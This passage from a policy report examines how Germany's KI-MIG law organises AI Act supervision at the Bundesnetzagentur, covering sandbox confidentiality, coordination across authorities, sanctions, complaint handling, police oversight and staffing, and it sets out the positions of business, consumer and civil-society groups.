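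We can't learn this from the German pilot either, because the Bundesnetzagentur would not normally have had to judge the two medical products later. The conflict will be stronger in its own field, for example if it admits a maker of recruitment software to its sandbox and later receives a complaint from a rejected job applicant.

The appliedAI Institute proposes separating the sandbox from market surveillance. It argues that market surveillance is necessarily cautious, while a sandbox needs room for experiments. The recommendations in its policy brief call for an organisationally independent entity to run the sandbox, but the main text calls only for a separate unit within the authority, which would make its own decisions while working closely with market surveillance.

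The more modest version fits the AI Act better, because only a competent authority can establish a sandbox. It would also keep more of the benefits. According to ZEVEDI, sandbox results can count in the conformity assessment partly because surveillance authorities have taken part and seen the technology early. These authorities are also supposed to learn from the experience. Completely separating the two groups of staff would protect companies' secrets, but the inspectors would learn much less.

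Johannes Buchheim, one of ZEVEDI's project leads for the pilot, said in the network's podcast that observing a system closely could reveal additional problems and lead to stricter rules as well as looser ones. A company might accept the risk of stricter rules for the whole industry but still want to know whether its own disclosures could lead to proceedings against it.

A reasonable compromise would be to have different people handle the sandbox project and any later investigation of the same product. The investigators would receive the exit report, and written rules would determine which other documents they could see. Serious dangers would have to be an exception, since the authority could not ignore a risk to patients just because it had learned of it in the sandbox. Few specialist posts are planned for the agency's AI work, so this division would be difficult in fields where only one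 or two people have the expertise.

Müller did not address this question in his two statements on sandboxes, and the agency does not appear to have announced how it will staff its sandbox. ZEVEDI recommends agreeing on precise confidentiality terms before a project begins, in writing if necessary. For a company considering applying, the most important term may be who can read its file after it leaves the sandbox.

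## How have business, consumer and civil-society groups responded?

Most groups have responded to the German law, the KI-MIG, and the Bundesnetzagentur's role in it rather than to Müller's own words. None of the statements discussed here appears to name him, though some concern the powers of the agency's president. Nearly all the statements date from before the law took effect, and some criticise drafts that the government later changed. The most detailed are written opinions for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 23 March 2026.

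### One contact point, many supervisors

Business associations broadly welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur. Bitkom called it a pragmatic approach in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The employers' federation BDA argued in *Fokus auf Pragmatismus und Innovation* (2025) that small firms in particular must know whom to ask and need quick, unbureaucratic advice. In its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the KI Bundesverband also praised the automatic approval of real-world tests after 30 days without a reply.

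The Startup-Verband, which represents German start-ups, welcomed giving small firms priority for advice and sandbox places. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), it wanted specialist supervisors such as BaFin to enable innovation too. Nine months later, Müller called his own agency an "enabler", though there is no sign he took the word from the association.

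Businesses worry most about the number of other authorities. Each state supervises the AI in its own public bodies, so, as the KI Bundesverband pointed out, a company that sells learning software to schools throughout Germany may have to deal with 16 authorities. Even if only one authority formally supervises the manufacturer, those supervising the schools can set different requirements for the same product. Lajla Fetic of the appliedAI Institute expected a three-digit number of market surveillance authorities with AI tasks. Spain and Poland each named one central authority, according to Fetic's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

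The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK, 2026) reported that some trade media had read a clause on financial supervision to mean that local trade offices and chambers of commerce would have to supervise the AI of insurance brokers. It considered this a misreading, but calculated that this interpretation would have created at least 450 more supervisors, some in municipalities with little more than 1,000 inhabitants.

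The digital ministry's original draft of 2025 would have let the Bundesnetzagentur supervise state bodies as well, rather than splitting supervision between the federal government and the states. The states' data protection authorities called this unconstitutional for AI used in state tasks, and Hamburg insisted that the law respect the federal division of powers. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, said at a Science Media Center press briefing that every state runs its own school system, so a federal agency that supervises AI in schools interferes with it. He still thought it worth trying to keep supervision uniform through agreements with the states. The government instead left the supervision of AI used in state tasks to the states, which met the constitutional objection but made the companies' problem worse.

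Business groups then asked for binding coordination. Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI Bundesverband, proposed that one authority, usually the Bundesnetzagentur, should draft a common position on important legal questions. A state authority could depart from it only by publicly giving its reasons. Kilian (2026) argued in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* that voluntary coordination had often failed to prevent differences in data protection. On the day of the Bundestag vote, Bitkom was still warning of "16 different interpretations".

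The final law hardly meets this demand. The Coordination and Competence Centre still cannot overrule another authority. The states may delegate their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, and if enough of them did, that would solve the problem for school software.

The government held that the German law creates no new burdens. According to the ministry's September 2025 draft, companies' duties follow directly from the AI Act, and the German law only names the authorities and organises their work (BMDS, 2025). The DIHK replied that the structure of supervision largely determines how much compliance costs. It also criticised a planned evaluation after three years as too late, and the final law adds an evaluation of the supervisory structure within 18 months.

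Companies also depend on private testing bodies, which an authority must approve before they can certify high-risk products. Bitkom feared long queues like those under the EU's rules for medical devices. The TÜV-Verband, whose members are product-testing companies, also called for these approval procedures to be set up quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *TÜV-Verband begrüßt gebündelte KI-Aufsicht* (2026). The high-risk rules have since been postponed, which has given the authorities more time.

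### Advice before fines

The BDA wanted "advice before punishment" to be the guiding principle. It said that a company breaking the rules for the first time, or in a new kind of case, should normally receive a warning without payment, and that advice should precede every sanction. The DIHK was a little more cautious and asked authorities to check whether a warning would be enough before imposing a first fine. It also wanted no fines until the necessary guidelines had been available for long enough and the advice centres were running. *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, an industry statement in the Bundestag's lobby register, went further and argued that sanctions should be only a secondary task for the authorities.

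The final law lets the authority decide whether to give a warning first. Germany's general law on administrative offences, to which the KI-MIG refers, allows such warnings in minor cases. A warning would suit a shop that forgot to label its chatbot, but would be a poor fit for an employer that secretly analyses its workers' emotions, even if this is the employer's first offence.

The DIHK's most far-reaching proposal was a new paragraph in the law that would have obliged market surveillance authorities to use their discretion "as far as possible with the aim of promoting innovation". It thought the bill focused too much on administration, complaints and risk, and too little on building a successful AI industry.

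Such a clause would have affected decisions where Müller has some freedom, such as which products to inspect first and whether to fine a company. He would still have had to act against dangerous products, but whenever the agency had a choice, the clause would have given innovation priority over the AI Act's other aims. For example, the agency might have had to justify choosing an inspection that was more inconvenient for industry than the alternative. Under Article 1, the Act is supposed to support innovation and also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

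The final law does not appear to contain the clause. It does require the government to examine, in the second evaluation, whether enforcement has been innovation-friendly as well as effective. This is a weaker version of the idea, because a company cannot cite that standard to avoid a fine.

Businesses did not get individual advice either. The bill offered public bodies an assessment of whether a particular system was high-risk, and the DIHK argued that companies needed the same. Kilian asked for a confidential procedure in which a company could discuss an unfinished product with the agency. The final law still limits the assessments to public bodies, so companies can only use the AI Service Desk's general guidance or apply for a place in the sandbox.

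The DIHK also wanted authorities to show companies how to change a product so that it falls into a lower risk class. This can help everyone, for example if a recruitment tool stops scoring applicants and only sorts their files by format. It becomes a problem if the company changes only the product's description and the software still decides who gets an interview.

### What consumer advocates want

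In its opinion for the hearing, the consumer federation vzbv, which Müller once led, asks his agency to do a lot more for consumers. The draft provided for exchanges between supervisors and companies, for instance in the sandbox, but not with consumer groups, trade unions and researchers. Miika Blinn (2026), writing for vzbv in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, saw this as an imbalance in favour of business.

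Blinn's main example is the handling of complaints. He welcomed the plan for a central office at the Bundesnetzagentur because consumers would not have to find out which authority is responsible. But a complaint about a bank's credit-scoring software would then go to BaFin, which might communicate by letter, email or even fax, and Blinn feared that people would give up. He wanted all messages to continue through the Bundesnetzagentur's portal, and pointed out that the agency already remains the contact throughout complaints about online platforms.

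Under the final law, the agency only has to tell people where it has sent their complaint, which is less than the single channel vzbv asked for. The government had also dropped the words "easily accessible" and "user-friendly" from the bill's text. It still promised a citizen-friendly system using modern technology in the explanatory notes, but Blinn objected that such notes are not binding.

The AI Act also gives people the right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays an important part in a decision about them. Blinn wanted the government to make clear that the supervisors must enforce this right. The final law largely settles this, since authorities can fine a company that refuses an explanation. However, the fine is capped at €50,000, a small amount for a large bank.

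His other major request was an independent AI advisory board with 16 members: eight from civil society, including consumer associations, four from research and four from business associations. The board could raise problems the agency had not noticed, which is harder for outsiders to do if the agency consults them only when it wants an opinion. The bill instead required the coordination centre to involve these groups "appropriately" and regularly. Blinn complained that one hearing a year would satisfy that wording. The final law still makes involving outside groups one of the centre's tasks but does not appear to create the board.

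### Who should supervise police and migration uses?

Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that studies automated decisions, agreed that the Bundesnetzagentur should coordinate AI supervision but objected to its role in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. The law puts federal bodies' high-risk systems in these fields under the independent chamber that Müller chairs.

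Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, doubted that the chamber would be independent enough. It takes no instructions, but the federal government has the final say on who becomes the agency's president and vice-presidents, the three people who make up the chamber. Müller, for example, supervises the police and border authorities of the same government that decides on his proposed second term. He wouldn't necessarily go easy on them, but a president who wants another term has a reason not to upset the government.

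Sombetzki also questioned the members' expertise because one vice-president was responsible only for energy. By contrast, the federal data protection commissioner is elected by the Bundestag, has her own section in the federal budget and must have experience in data protection.

The legal dispute is about Article 74 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give this supervision to data protection authorities or to another authority that meets the same conditions EU law sets for data protection supervisors in policing. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, reads the second option as a way to use existing authorities with enforcement experience. It added that EU lawmakers could agree on exceptions to the ban on certain police uses of AI only because suitable supervision was guaranteed. Hacker thought the chamber might violate EU law and warned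 of infringement proceedings. Many other member states had chosen their data protection authorities.

In May 2024, the data protection authorities offered in *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024) to take over all AI market surveillance. By September 2025, the state authorities were defending only their claim to oversee the sensitive fields. In their press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, called the ministry's plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

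The government replied in its explanatory notes that these authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience in product regulation. In the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the federal commissioner rejected this as a problematic generalisation, because protecting fundamental rights is itself part of AI regulation. The government's argument is stronger for ordinary products than for police software, where the main issue, as Hacker said, is how the police use a system rather than how quickly a company can bring it to market.

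The KI Bundesverband defended the chamber. Kilian agreed that police and border authorities might have a strong interest in using AI without controls, but thought the chamber could supervise them independently while drawing on the agency's staff and technology. Fetic took a middle position, asking for a more independent chamber with more expertise in fundamental rights.

The final law kept the chamber and its three members. The chamber's remit is smaller than in the first draft because the states now supervise their own police forces, and a state could still give this task to its data protection authority. The federal commissioner also wanted data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for other supervisors to prevent contradictory decisions. The final law does not include this either, though she welcomed her colleagues' guaranteed role in the sandbox.

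The law also appears to leave out Sombetzki's proposal for a compulsory public register of all AI systems in federal authorities, to be run by the Bundesnetzagentur. The EU database will list only some of these systems, with little information on each, so people affected by the others may never learn that they have grounds for complaint.

### Does the agency have enough staff?

Business and civil society both thought the planned staff too small. An early draft had asked for three times as many posts as the bill that went to the Bundestag:

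| Planned for AI supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur | Draft of August 2025 | Bill of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 129 | 43 |
| Posts for specialist work | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| Annual staff costs for specialist work | €9.79 million | €3.678 million |

The totals come from Blinn, and the other figures for the two drafts come from Sombetzki. Bitkom spoke of just over 60 additional employees, but it probably included staff at other authorities.

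The states took over part of the work, which may justify some of the cut, but that alone hardly explains the loss of two thirds of the posts. Blinn called the reduction incomprehensible and noted that the government had planned 99 posts at the same agency for enforcing the law on digital services. Kilian compared the 43 posts with the roughly 55 employees of Spain's AI authority, which has somewhat narrower tasks and a much smaller AI industry to supervise. He also cited surveys suggesting that 20 to 40 per cent of companies' AI systems could be high-risk. These would still be a minority, as Müller said, but 33 specialists would have a large number to oversee.

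The agency may also find it difficult to hire IT experts. Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the Science Media Center briefing that the public service often offers them temporary jobs at a grammar-school teacher's pay grade. The BDA had therefore urged the agency to start training its existing staff before the law passed. Most of the agency's employees work on energy, telecommunications, post and rail, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to enforce the AI Act.

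The government's answer was to wait and see whether more capacity was needed. According to Kilian, the bill's explanatory notes mention an evaluation that might show this. He wanted staffing to grow automatically with the workload, without new budget negotiations each time.

In August 2026 Moraht said the gap between the posts and the calculated need was huge. That gap covers all the agency's work on digital services and platforms, including the Digital Services Act, the Data Act on access to data and the EU's rules on political advertising as well as the AI Act. We therefore can't tell how many of the missing people would have worked on AI. The 43 posts in the bill are still the latest detailed figure for AI alone, and it is unclear how many of them the agency has filled.

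For now, this number of specialists may be enough, since the AI Service Desk received few enquiries in its first months and most high-risk rules do not apply yet. It looks too small for when they do, because the same specialists would have to test complex systems, run a sandbox, help write technical standards and coordinate at least 100 authorities. Hacker's warning is relevant to companies that hope a weak authority will leave them alone, because an underfunded agency cannot advise them either.

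### Where the camps agree and differ

Despite their different slogans, both camps want the Bundesnetzagentur to be a strong central contact with enough staff. The DIHK, which represents businesses, proposed that complainants receive a confirmation within 7 days and a result within 30. This would benefit consumers, and an accused company would know sooner whether it faces an investigation.

Business and consumer groups also both support an advisory board, but they disagree about who should sit on it. A chamber of commerce quoted by the DIHK wanted business representatives, especially from smaller companies, while vzbv would give civil society half the seats. Sombetzki wanted board members to be able to read the exit reports of sandbox projects. Companies that worry about their trade secrets would probably resist this.

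The groups disagree mainly about what the agency should do first. Business groups want guidelines, quick advice and sandbox places before the first fines. AlgorithmWatch and vzbv want a complaints system that people can use, and practical help for those who want an explanation of a decision. Neither Sombetzki nor Blinn asked the agency to fine companies without warning. But the agency has only 33 specialists, so answering start-ups' questions leaves them less time for complaints from people such as rejected job applicants, and the law does not specify how Müller should divide that time.
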